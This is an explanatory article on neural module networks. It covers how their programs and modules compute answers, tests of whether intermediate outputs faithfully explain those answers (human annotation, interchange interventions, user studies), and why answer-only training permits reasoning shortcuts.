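# Faithfulness of intermediate outputs in neural module networks

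## How a neural module network answers a question

A neural module network (NMN) is a machine-learning model that answers a question by turning it into a small program and running one module for each step. A module is a small neural network, or sometimes a fixed function, meant to perform a single operation such as finding, filtering or counting objects. Researchers developed the design for questions about images and later applied it to passages of text. They use separate modules because questions share parts. As Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues observed in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015), which introduced the design, "where is the dog?" shares one part with "what color is the dog?" and another with "where is the cat?". A model that learns the parts separately should be able to recombine them to answer questions it has never seen.

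The program can also explain the answer, since a person can read it and inspect each intermediate output, meaning whatever one module passes to the next. It does so only if each module performs its intended operation, the one its name suggests, and later measurements found that modules often do not.

### Parser and executor

An NMN has two parts. The parser maps the question to a program, and the executor runs the program on an image or a passage. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, use the sentence "All the dogs are black", which the model has to judge true or false of what it is shown. The program is

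`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

and it reads from the inside outwards. One branch finds the dogs and counts them. The other finds the dogs, keeps the black ones and counts those. At the root of the tree, `equal` compares the two counts.

Andreas and colleagues built their trees with an off-the-shelf grammatical parser and a few rules. Leaves of the parse became modules that locate things, inner nodes became modules that shift or combine locations, and the root became a module that produces the answer. This worked for most simple questions about objects but badly for others. For example, "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" was parsed as `be(people, likely)`. *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) replaced the rules with a learned parser, a recurrent network that reads the question and outputs module names one at a time. Because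 the network outputs a sequence, the paper writes the tree in reverse Polish notation, with arguments before their function. The black-dogs program becomes find, count, find, filter, count, equal. Each module takes a fixed number of inputs, so the sequence determines the tree.

The module names alone leave open which word each module should work on. In the 2015 network the word was part of the module. `attend[dog]` and `attend[red]` had separate weights, and the version for natural photographs needed 1,995 such instances. Hu and colleagues use a single `find` and hand it the word as an input. When the parser emits a module, it also gives each word i of the question a weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to one, and the module receives the weighted average

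x = Σᵢ αᵢ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the vector for word i. If the weight on "dogs" is 0.96 and each of the other four words gets 0.01, then x is very nearly the vector for "dogs", and `find[dogs]` is shorthand for that. In Hu's network wᵢ is a plain word embedding. Later networks take it from a large pretrained encoder, which produces contextualised representations: the vector for a word also carries information about the words around it. The vector for "dogs" may then already contain something of "black", even when the attention falls on "dogs" alone.

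### The black-dogs program on four boxes

Visual-NMN, Subramanian and colleagues' network for images, starts with an object detector that proposes 36 boxes per image. The modules that deal with objects pass on one probability for each box. The example below uses only four boxes and invented probabilities, but its arithmetic follows the simplest version of the network.

| Box | find[dogs] | score for "black" | filter[black](find[dogs]) |
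|---|---|---|---|
| Black dog | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.912 |
| Brown dog | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.038 |
| Black cat | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.048 |
| Red sofa | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Sum | 2.00 | | 1.00 |

`find` computes a learned score for each box from the box's vector and the vector of the module's word. `filter` computes the same kind of score for its own word and multiplies it by the box's input probability, so the cat gets a low probability even though it is black. `count` has no learned weights in this version and adds up the column.

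The two sums, 2.00 and 1.00, are not yet whole numbers that one could compare. The network treats each as the centre of a normal distribution and gives the whole number k the area under the curve between k − 0.5 and k + 0.5. `equal` then computes the probability that the two counts, a and b, coincide:

Pr(a = b) = Σₖ Pr(a = k) · Pr(b = k)

With a standard deviation of 0.25, again an invented figure, the first count is 2 with probability 0.954 and the second is 1 with probability 0.954. The counts are equal almost only when one of them is off by one. The total probability that they are equal is 0.04, so the model answers False. If the brown dog were also black, with a score of 0.96, the filtered column would add up to 1.87 and the probability of equality would be about 0.89, so the model would answer True.

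Because every operation here is a smooth function of its inputs, training can propagate the error in the final answer back through `equal` and `count` to adjust the weights of `filter` and `find`, even though nobody has labeled any boxes.

### From image grids to passages of text

Later networks changed what the modules exchange, and so how much a person can learn from an intermediate output. In the 2015 network, the modules mostly exchanged heat maps over the positions of the image. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", two attention modules locate the red shapes and the circles, a re-attention module shifts the circle map upwards, a combination module intersects the two maps, and a measurement module checks whether anything is left. A fifth type, classification, names a property of the region, such as its colour. On SHAPES, a synthetic set that Andreas and colleagues made for such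 questions, the network scored 90.6 per cent, against 65.3 for an earlier model without modules. For natural photographs, they blended the network's prediction with that of a recurrent network that read only the question, so that the system could use the fact that bears are usually brown to answer "what color is the bear?". The modules alone scored 42.7 per cent on the photographs and the blend scored 54.8, so a good part of the performance came from outside the program.

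Most of the work that followed used CLEVR, a diagnostic dataset that Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016) designed to contain few biases that a model could exploit. It consists of rendered scenes of simple solids with automatically generated questions, each annotated with the reasoning it requires. For the question "how many other things are there of the same size as the matte ball?", the program in the notation of Hu and colleagues is `count(relocate(find()))`, where `relocate` moves the attention from the ball to the objects of its size. Their modules pass attention maps over a grid of 15 by 10 positions, and their network answered 83.7 per cent of the test questions correctly.

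In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) gave up readable intermediate outputs. Their modules all share one generic architecture and pass each other tensors with 128 numbers at each position of a 14-by-14 grid. The best version reached 96.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.6 per cent for human workers. In *Transparency by Design*, Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) aimed to keep that accuracy and make the intermediate outputs readable again. Their modules for locating objects pass a single number between zero and one for each position. They wrote the logical And and Or by hand, as the elementwise minimum and maximum of two maps, because these operations don't need to be learned. Their first network scored 98.7 per cent. Looking at its maps, they noticed faint attention on empty background and a grid too coarse to separate neighbouring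 objects. After they corrected both, the network reached 99.1 per cent.

CLEVR's scenes and sentences are artificial. *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (2018) introduced NLVR2, which pairs natural photographs with human-written captions that often contain numbers, quantifiers and negation. The model receives two photographs and one sentence, such as "the right image contains a brown dog with its tongue extended", and must predict whether the sentence is true. Visual-NMN runs on this dataset and has extra modules that restrict a step to the left or right image.

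The standard test for text is *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a set of 96,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about paragraphs. Answering them takes addition, counting or sorting, as in "How many touchdowns did the Vikings score in the first half?" The best systems at the time scored 32.7 on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping answers, and human experts scored 96.4. Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*, built a module network for the questions that their modules could in principle handle, about a quarter of the dataset. The modules exchange probability distributions over the words (tokens) of the passage and over the numbers and dates in it. For "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?" the program is `relocate(find-max-num(filter(find())))`. `find` puts its probability on every mention of a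 field goal, `filter` keeps those in the second quarter, `find-max-num` selects the one with the largest number, and `relocate` moves to the kicker's name.

Picking a maximum is normally all-or-nothing, so no error signal can pass through it. Gupta and colleagues make it smooth by computing the probability that each number is the largest of three random draws from the distribution. Suppose the passage contains the numbers 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. All three draws are at most 3 with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so at least one is a 4 with probability 0.488. The operation thus raises the weight on 4 from 0.2 to 0.488 and leaves the rest on 2 and 3. With a pretrained encoder, the network scored 77.4 F1 on the subset of DROP it was tested on, against 76.5 for the best model without modules. Subramanian and colleagues added modules to Gupta's set to make Text-NMN, the counterpart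 of Visual-NMN for passages. *Teaching Neural Module Networks to Do Arithmetic* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) later added modules for addition and subtraction. In a newer family of systems, a large language model writes the program and calls ready-made vision models to run it. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) treats VisProg as the classical example of these systems.

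### Supervision of answers, programs and intermediate outputs

Training data can supervise an NMN's final answer, its program, or the outputs of its individual modules. Answer supervision gives only the correct final answer, and all of these networks use it. Program supervision supplies a gold program, written by annotators or derived from annotations, that specifies which modules run and in what order. Output supervision specifies what a particular module should return, such as which boxes contain dogs. Even a gold program for every question gives the network no direct information about what `find` should return.

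Training on answers alone is difficult because the parser and modules have to learn at the same time. Johnson and colleagues point out that the parser must choose among modules that do not yet do anything sensible, while the modules must produce right answers from programs that may misstate the question. On CLEVR, Hu and colleagues' network reached 69.0 per cent accuracy when it searched for programs from scratch, 78.9 when it imitated programs derived from the dataset's annotations, and 83.7 when it searched further after the imitation. Fairly few programs may be enough, though. Johnson and colleagues got 88.6 per cent with 9,000 gold programs and 95.4 with 18,000, close to the 96.9 they got with all 700,000. Mascharka and colleagues trained on gold programs throughout and used a parser only at test time. Visual-NMN has no parser. It receives gold programs and the gold attention over words,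 so a bad parse cannot explain a module's errors.

Output supervision is the rarest kind, and among these early models only Gupta and colleagues used it. Of their 20,000 training questions, 2,000 had programs, which came from hand-written patterns, and 1,000 had module outputs, which they guessed by rule. For a question about the longest touchdown, they assumed that `find-num` should return the number nearest each occurrence of "touchdown" in the passage. These output labels raised the score only from 76.3 to 77.4. A training term that needs no labels had a much larger effect. It rewards the modules for linking an event to numbers, dates and names within ten words of it. When Gupta and colleagues removed it, the version with the smaller encoder fell from 73.1 to 57.3, and the version with the pretrained encoder failed to train.

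### What the early papers claimed

Andreas and colleagues acknowledged that a name like `combine[and]` is only a label. Nothing in the initial weights makes that module compute an intersection. They wrote that modules "acquire these behaviors as a byproduct of the end-to-end training procedure". They also concluded that joint training "correctly allocates responsibilities among modules", based on accuracy on SHAPES and the appearance of some heat maps.

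Hu and colleagues called their model "more interpretable as one can explicitly see the underlying reasoning procedure". They also wrote of each module that "we do not restrict its behavior during training". This allowed a `find` module in one of their examples, which should have located a metallic red thing, to attend to the word "right" as well. They interpreted this as `find` concentrating on the left half of the image because a later module would look to the right of the object. They present this as an advantage of learned attention, and it may improve accuracy, but a person reading the program would expect `find` to return red metal things anywhere in the image.

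Johnson and colleagues make the boldest claim, that "the individual modules do in fact perform their intended functions". Their evidence is a set of pictures, computed from gradients at the last step of the network, that show which parts of the image most affect the answer scores. When they swapped one module for another, such as "left" for "right" or "and" for "or", both the answer and the highlighted region changed. This shows that the choice of module affects the result, but not what the module passed on. Mascharka and colleagues objected to using such pictures for intermediate steps. Gradients run backwards through the network, so the picture for one module depends on the modules after it. In their example, the region highlighted for a brown cylinder changed when the question asked about its size instead of its colour.

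Mascharka and colleagues claimed "an unprecedented level of transparency in the neural network" for their own network. To support this, they checked on 10,000 generated questions whether the centre of each attended region fell on the right object. The final network had a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.98. The first version already answered 98.7 per cent of CLEVR correctly but had a precision of 0.41, mostly because it attended to empty background. The check covers only the modules that locate objects by a property. Modules that read off a colour or compare two sizes still pass feature maps that nobody can inspect by eye.

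Gupta and colleagues describe their text network as having "interpretable intermediate outputs by design". The design guarantees that every output is a distribution over words, numbers or dates that a person can look up in the passage, but not that `find` selects the right words. Subramanian and colleagues note that the earlier work had mostly relied on inspecting a few examples to check this.

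## What it takes for the program to explain the answer

To treat an NMN's program as the explanation of its answer is to rely on a short argument with two premises.

- Premise 1: the network computes its answer only through the outputs of its modules, in the order that the program gives.
- Premise 2: each module performs its intended operation.

If both premises are true, the program explains the answer. For example, the network answers False to "All the dogs are black" because it found two dogs, kept the one that was black, and compared two with one. Subramanian and colleagues point out that earlier work had assumed premise 2. They mostly assume premise 1 themselves, since the problem they describe is a network that runs its modules in program order, but whose modules do the wrong jobs.

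A program can explain the network's answer even if it doesn't fit the question. The parser of the 2015 network turned a question about a work day into `be(people, likely)`. The modules may still have run exactly that program, in which case it would correctly explain the answer, even though the answer would be useless.

### How either premise could fail

Premise 1 is false if information reaches the answer by a route that the program doesn't show. The 2015 network has such a route because Andreas and colleagues blended the modules' prediction with that of a network that read only the question. An earlier question-only network scored 48.8 per cent on the same photographs, more than the modules scored alone. The program may therefore have contributed very little to some of the blended answers.

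Text-NMN has a module called `extract-answer`, which predicts the answer directly from the encoded passage. A program can consist of this module alone. Such a program isn't misleading, but it doesn't show a reader the steps that led to the answer.

The extra inputs of ordinary modules are a less obvious route. In the 2017 network of Hu and colleagues, a module can use the image features and a vector of question words as well as the outputs of earlier modules. Some of this is unavoidable, since `filter[black]` has to consult the image to tell which dogs are black. But the module that produces the answer has the same access. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, describe a successor, Stack-NMN, whose `Answer` module computes

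y = W₁ᵀ (W₂ Σ(a ⊙ x) ⊙ W₃ c)

Here a is the attention map from the previous module, x is the image features, c is the vector of question words, and the W's are learned weights. The symbol ⊙ is elementwise multiplication, and the sum runs over the positions of the image. The map a determines which positions count, but everything else that goes into the answer comes from x and c. If a covered the whole image, `Answer` would have to do most of the computation itself.

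So premise 1 needs a qualification. A module may read the image and the question, but only to perform its own operation. A diagram of the architecture doesn't show whether a trained network follows this restriction. In one of Subramanian and colleagues' examples, a version of Visual-NMN whose `count` module could read image features returned the correct count of three, even though `find` had assigned meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes.

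The program that Stack-NMN displays may differ from the one it runs. At every step it executes all its modules and averages their results by weight, but a person sees only the module with the highest weight. Hu and colleagues found that, after training, a single module had over 98 per cent of the weight at a typical step, and over 99.99 per cent if gold programs had supervised the training. When they forced the network to run only the top module at each step, accuracy on CLEVR was 90.0 per cent without gold programs and 94.8 per cent with them, a loss of less than four points in each case. The displayed sequence of modules accounts for most of this network's answers.

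Premise 2 is false if a module computes something other than what its name suggests. A pattern of errors would refute the premise, such as `find[dogs]` returning only the black dogs whenever the sentence mentions black. A single error isn't enough, since a module can perform the right operation badly. Training on answers alone can produce such a pattern, because it allows modules to take over each other's work.

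### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that led the model to its answer, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, if a text generator trained on human-written explanations comments on another model's decisions, its comments will sound convincing but may have no connection with how that model decides. To illustrate the harm, the paper describes a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

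The programs of an NMN are plausible almost automatically, because people chose the module names and, in many of these networks, also wrote the gold programs or the rules that generated them. This plausibility is not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still needs to be verified. They cite attention weights, which researchers had treated as explanations until later work cast doubt on them.

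They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it loses information and won't match the model on every input. A critic can therefore always find a counterexample. They want faithfulness judged by degree, which might vary between models, tasks, regions of the input space, or even single inputs. On this view, an NMN's program could explain its answers about dogs quite well but its answers about safety pins badly.

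Subramanian and colleagues present their own measure, module-wise faithfulness, as one example of this graded approach. It measures how closely each module's output agrees with the output that people annotate for that step. But it is hard to reconcile with another of Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendations, which is to keep human labels out of the evaluation of faithfulness. They argue that labels express what the model ought to do, whereas an explanation has to account for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

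Using human labels for NMNs has a reasonable defence. A heat map over a text shows only which words mattered to the model. Reading `find[dogs]` as "the network located the dogs" also involves a claim about the picture, which nobody can check without knowing where the dogs are. Human labels are therefore evidence about premise 2 but not about premise 1, which matters in the two cases below.

### A weak detector and an ignored output

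If `find` recognizes brown dogs poorly in the four-box black-dogs example, it might give the brown dog a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.95. The first count then falls from 2.00 to 1.10 and the filtered count from 1.00 to 0.96. The probability that the two are equal rises from 0.04 to 0.89, so the network wrongly answers True. An annotator who has drawn boxes around both dogs will penalize `find` for missing one of them. But the network answered True because it detected only one dog and that dog was black, and the outputs show every step of this process correctly.

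Some of the low scores Subramanian and colleagues measured are probably of this kind. The object detector does not always propose a box that matches the annotator's, so even perfect modules could have scored only 0.89 out of 1. `find` scored 0.71 on dogs, which are common in NLVR2, and 0.05 on safety pins, though the network may well use whatever `find[safety pin]` returns.

Now suppose instead that `find` correctly gives both dogs 0.95, but the last module has access to the whole image and has learned to answer directly from that. The outputs of `find` agree fully with the annotator, but they only show where the dogs are, not how the network reached its answer. The 2015 network could behave like this whenever its question-only part determined the answer.

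Agreement with annotation therefore fails in both cases as a test of what the network used. The score is low where the outputs explain the answer and high where they don't, because it compares the outputs with the picture and doesn't measure how they relate to the answer.

The weak detector leaves some doubt about premise 2. A person who saw only the program would wrongly believe that the network had found both dogs. The outputs for this one sentence could also be identical whether `find` is bad at detecting brown dogs or has learned to return black dogs. Telling these apart would require running `find[dogs]` on the same picture with a sentence that doesn't mention black, in which case the weak detector would still miss the brown dog.

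### Replacing an intermediate output

An experimenter can test whether a network uses an intermediate output by changing that output and seeing whether the answer changes. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) developed a general method for this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. It is based on the interchange intervention, in which the experimenter takes an internal value from the network's run on one input and inserts it into the run on another.

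Their illustration is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first adds x and y, holds the sum at some location L, and then adds z. On the input (1, 2, 3) the network outputs 6. The experimenter runs it on (4, 5, 6) as well, copies whatever arises at L, which should represent 9, and puts it in place of the value at L in the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the later computation ignores L, and an output of 15 that L carries the third number too. The hypothesis holds in full if

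C(a, with S from a′) = N(a, with L from a′)

for every pair of inputs a and a′. C is the hypothesised algorithm, S its intermediate sum, and N the network.

Real networks rarely pass for every pair, so Geiger and colleagues measured how widely the equation held. They trained two networks to judge the logical relation between sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". One, built on the pretrained language model BERT, got 88 per cent right, and the other, a recurrent network, got 46 per cent. For each intermediate step of the algorithm that had generated the correct labels, they took 1,000 examples, tested all one million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap had the predicted result. The set had to include at least one swap that should change the answer, because otherwise a network could pass even if the location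 had no effect on its output. For almost every step, they found a substantial set for the BERT network and a much smaller one for the recurrent network. This is the kind of graded result that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted, and it applies only to the inputs in the set.

Geiger and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal vectors. The probes could recover the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location tested, whereas the swaps worked at only a few. They also built a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. Like a probe, agreement with human annotation can show that the right information is present without showing that anything depends on it.

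An NMN should be easier to test than BERT because the experimenter already knows where to intervene, which is where `count` passes its output to `equal`. On the picture with one black dog and one brown dog, an experimenter could replace the first count, 2.00, with a count of 1.00 from a picture of a single dog. According to the program, the two counts should then agree. With the arithmetic of the simplest Visual-NMN, the probability of equality would rise from 0.04 to 0.91, and the answer would change from False to True. This change is guaranteed in that version because `equal` has no other input. The experiment becomes informative when a later module has other inputs, as the `Answer` module of Stack-NMN does.

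Outputs of `find` are harder to swap because they are probabilities for the boxes in one particular picture, and in another picture they would be matched to the wrong objects. The experimenter can edit them instead. With the weak detector, raising the brown dog's probability from 0.05 to 0.95 changes the answer back to False, as expected from the program, so the network was using the output. In the case of the ignored output, no edit changes the answer.

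Geiger and colleagues derive the predicted answer from the correct intermediate value for the second input. If a weak detector got that value wrong, the swap counts as a failure, so their test checks both whether an output is correct and whether the rest of the program uses it. A test of use alone would derive the prediction by running the rest of the program on the inserted output, including any mistakes in it.

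*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that a successful swap shows that changing a component is enough to change the behaviour, but that the same behaviour might still come about in another way. Premise 1 is that the answer comes *only* through the modules. Testing that would require a second experiment, changing the picture while holding the module outputs fixed and checking that the answer stays the same.

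Non-exhaustive searches of the preprint literature found no interchange intervention on a neural module network. The closest recent work studies other kinds of model. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) studies vision-language models on compositional questions about images. For each operation in a question, it replaces the internal vectors for the relevant object with the average vector of the image and measures how much less probable the correct answer becomes. A large drop shows that the answer depends on the object, but not that the model performs the named operation on it. *CAuSE* (2025) uses interchange interventions to train explanations of classifiers that take images and text. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses them to train the network itself, so that swaps have the effects a chosen algorithm predicts.

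*Circuit Condensation* (2026) shows how such a test might look on an NMN. It tests a published account of how the language model GPT-2 predicts which name comes next in a sentence. In the unmodified model, swapping the last step of the account gave the predicted answer 99.5 per cent of the time. Swapping the step before it succeeded 64.5 per cent of the time, and 93.0 per cent after training meant to concentrate the behaviour in fewer components. Swapping arbitrarily chosen components succeeded between 1 and 4 per cent of the time. Results for the last step barely differed between the two models, which is a reason to be wary of evidence like that of Johnson and colleagues, whose pictures came from the end of the network.

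### Mechanistic and behavioural faithfulness

Researchers studying models that write out their reasoning in words have divided tests in a similar way. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies models that drive a car from camera images. The model first writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre such as "lane keeping" or "turn right", then outputs a trajectory.

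They call such a model mechanistically faithful if the written steps are what causes the action. Formally, for any step zₖ and any replacement z′,

p(a | do(zₖ = z′), o, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁) = E[p(a | z_K)]

where a is the action, o the camera image and z_K the last written step. The notation do(zₖ = z′) means that the experimenter overwrites step k, and the average on the right runs over the later steps that follow from z′. The camera image appears only on the left, so once the experimenter has overwritten a step, the image can no longer affect the action. If one changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, even though the image had originally suggested staying in the lane.

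Behavioural faithfulness can be tested without intervention. Foutter and colleagues check five pairs for consistency: the image with the description, the description with the justification, the justification with the manoeuvre, and the trajectory with both the manoeuvre and the justification. A trace passes if all five pairs are consistent. They argue that a mechanistically faithful model always passes, but that an unfaithful one can pass too, because it can write a consistent trace and compute its action in some other way. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) had similarly argued that many supposed tests of faithfulness in language models compare a model's outputs only with one another.

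Their own data give some reason for concern. On 200 driving scenes, they compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often predicted better trajectories even where its written reasoning had stayed the same or worsened.

The distinction needs two adjustments before it applies to NMNs. First, the strict definition lets the image influence later steps only through earlier ones, and `filter[black]` breaks that rule by design. The qualified form of premise 1 is the nearest equivalent. Second, the proof that a mechanistically faithful model always passes the consistency checks assumes that a step caused by the one before also fits it in meaning. A car that overlooks a cyclist, describes the road as clear and drives on because of that description would fail the check of description against image, although the description did determine the action. The weak detector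 is the same kind of case. Comparing module outputs with human annotation is a behavioural test in Foutter and colleagues' sense, and for a network that makes perceptual mistakes, passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the outputs to have produced the answer.

### The human study of Stack-NMN

Before anyone scored module outputs systematically, Hu and colleagues asked people what they could learn from Stack-NMN's outputs. They compared two versions of Stack-NMN, one trained with gold programs (which they call expert layouts) and one without, against MAC, a network that also attends to parts of the image and the question step by step but has no separate modules. All three answer CLEVR questions.

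In the first experiment, evaluators saw the model's attention over the image and words at each step, along with its answer. They rated how well they understood what the model was doing, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the second, they saw the steps without the answer and judged whether the model had answered correctly. The model had answered half of the examples correctly, so guessing would succeed half the time.

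| Network | Clarity, 1 to 4 | Failure prediction | 95% interval | CLEVR accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN with expert layouts | 3.47 | 0.545 | 0.476–0.614 | 96.5 |
| Stack-NMN without | 3.33 | 0.625 | 0.558–0.692 | 93.0 |
| MAC | 2.46 | 0.565 | 0.496–0.634 | 98.9 |

People found both versions of Stack-NMN much clearer than MAC, perhaps partly because MAC always took 12 steps, more than Stack-NMN takes on average. But they were worst at predicting the failures of the version they found clearest, which was trained on expert layouts. Hu and colleagues suspect that this training teaches the network to produce an "intuitive" layout that "may not actually be how it is solving the problem". The other version has no expert layouts to imitate, so its layouts may better reflect how it gets the answer. If so, supervising the layouts would have made the explanation more plausible but less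 faithful, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms.

The numbers hardly support this explanation. Only the interval for the version without expert layouts excludes 0.5, and it shares the range from 0.558 to 0.614 with the expert version's interval and from 0.558 to 0.634 with MAC's. The width of the intervals implies about 200 judgements per network. If those judgements were independent, the difference of 0.08 between the two versions of Stack-NMN has a margin of error of nearly 0.10, so it could easily be due to chance.

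Having users spot a model's errors is also a doubtful measure of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would become very good at spotting errors, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. Attention maps could help in the same way if they just look messier on hard questions. Hu and colleagues report no comparison group that saw only the question and the image, so some of the users' success may reflect how hard a question looks.

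*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more favourable to prediction as a test, but uses a different kind of prediction. An observer sees a model's answer to one question, with or without the explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly altered question. If the explanation is faithful, observers should predict more accurately with it than without it. For an NMN, one might show a person the module outputs for "All the dogs are black" and ask what the network will answer when the sentence says "brown" instead. Hu and colleagues asked only whether the model was right, which a person can often guess without knowing how the model works.

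## Why right answers leave the modules' behaviour open

Suppose an image contains a black dog, a white dog and a black cat, and the question is "how many black dogs are there?" The program is

`count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`

and the right answer is 1. Answer supervision checks that number and nothing else. If `count` simply adds up what it receives, the two learned modules can divide the work in several ways and still get it right.

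| Division of work | find[dogs] returns | filter[black] keeps | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended operations | black dog, white dog | black dog | 1 |
| `find` does both jobs | black dog | black dog | 1 |
| `filter` does both jobs | all three animals | black dog | 1 |
| The modules swap jobs | black dog, black cat | black dog | 1 |

When `find` also does the filtering, it never returns the white dog, so `filter` changes nothing. A person reading the program would wrongly think that the network had located two dogs and then removed the white one.

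More images of these animals would not help. In the simplest version of Visual-NMN, a box's final probability is the score from `find` multiplied by the score from `filter`. For a black dog, both scores have to be 1. For a white dog, the product has to be 0, so `find`, `filter` or both must give it a score of 0. The same goes for the black cat. If every score is either 0 or 1, there are therefore 3 × 3 = 9 solutions. Only one is intended, but all nine give the correct answer for any number of black dogs, white dogs and black cats.

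Gradient descent does not particularly favour the intended solution either. Suppose that early in training the white dog gets 0.8 from `find` and 0.5 from `filter`. The dog then adds 0.40 to the count when it should add nothing. The derivative of the count is 0.5 with respect to the `find` score and 0.8 with respect to the `filter` score, so a training step lowers both scores. The step that trains `filter` to reject white things also trains `find` to reject white dogs. Once the `filter` score reaches zero, the derivative for `find` is zero, and this question can no longer correct `find`.

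Other questions can rule out the unintended solutions. "How many dogs are there?" has the program `count(find[dogs])` and the answer 2, so a `find` that returns only the black dog gets it wrong. Training on both questions leaves two of the nine solutions. In both solutions, `find` accepts the white dog and rejects the cat, and `filter` rejects the white dog. They differ in whether `filter` would accept a black cat, which doesn't affect the answers because no cat reaches it. Adding "How many black animals are there?" leaves only the intended solution, because the cat now has to pass `filter[black]`.

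But this works only if `find[dogs]` computes the same thing in every question. If its input contains information about the whole question, `find` can return only the black dogs when the question mentions black and all the dogs when it doesn't, and both answers will be right. If `filter` has the same information, all nine solutions to the first question are possible again.

Subramanian and colleagues show something like this in a trained network. Given "All the dogs are black" and an image where one dog wasn't black, a basic Visual-NMN correctly answered False, although `find[dogs]` had missed one of the dogs. They explain the miss as `find` doing the job of `filter` as well. This can't fully explain the right answer, because if `find` had returned only black dogs in both branches and every other module had worked as intended, the two counts would have been equal and the answer True. Some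 later module must also have departed from its intended operation.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Neuro-symbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with logical rules, has a general theory of the same problem. The theory covers models in which a neural network maps the input to concepts, such as whether the picture contains a red light, and a fixed reasoning layer then applies known rules to those concepts to get the answer. As in an NMN, training usually supervises only the answer.

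*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. Its main example is a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will stop the car whenever it should. If someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, it will drive on when there are people in the road. The network also gives bad explanations, because a car that stops for a pedestrian would report a red light as its reason, as *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) points out.

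The 2023 paper gives a way to count the shortcuts. Let g be the true intermediate values for an input, β the reasoning layer, and α a map that turns true values into learned ones. The map preserves the training labels if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data. The count rests on two assumptions, that the input determines g and that g determines the label. The number of deterministic solutions with the best possible fit is then

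N = Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data]

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The identity map, which leaves the true values as they are, always qualifies. Every other map in the sum is a shortcut.

The exclusive-or of two bits is a small enough case to count by hand. Its label is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

| True pair | Label | Readings that keep the label | One shortcut |
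|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 00 or 11 | 00 |
| 11 | 0 | 00 or 11 | 00 |
| 01 | 1 | 01 or 10 | 01 |
| 10 | 1 | 01 or 10 | 01 |

Each of the four pairs has two acceptable readings, so 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 possible maps preserve every label, and 15 of these are shortcuts. The shortcut in the last column always reads the first bit as 0 and encodes the whole answer in the second. This corresponds to `find` performing the whole computation while `filter` does nothing.

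The training data in this example already contains all four possible pairs. The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues states the general result that if the reasoning layer gives the same answer for two different sets of concepts, even unlimited data can't determine which concepts the network will learn. NMNs are an extreme case. With 36 boxes in an image, `find` has 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, possible all-or-nothing outputs. `count` reduces them to 37 numbers, and a comparison such as `equal` reduces those to True or False.

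### What rules shortcuts out

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four factors: the rules, the training data, the training objective and the architecture of the network that predicts the concepts. Changing any of these can remove some of the maps. For the exclusive-or of two bits, their conditions have the following effects.

| Added condition | Maps left |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Different true pairs must get different readings | 4 |
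| The same readings must also give the right "and" of the two bits | 4 |
| Annotators label the first bit of every pair | 1 |
| The network reads each bit without access to the other | 2 |
| Separate reading, and the right "and" as well | 1 |

Training the network to reconstruct its input from the concepts encourages it to read different pairs differently. The requirement about "and" is an instance of multi-task learning, in which several sets of rules use the same concepts and a map must satisfy them all. Labelling the first bit is enough here because the answer then determines the second. If the network reads each bit separately, the only shortcut left is to flip both bits, which would give the wrong "and". Incomplete data allows more maps. If the pair 11 never occurs in training, the network can read it as any pair, and the number of maps rises from 16 to 32.

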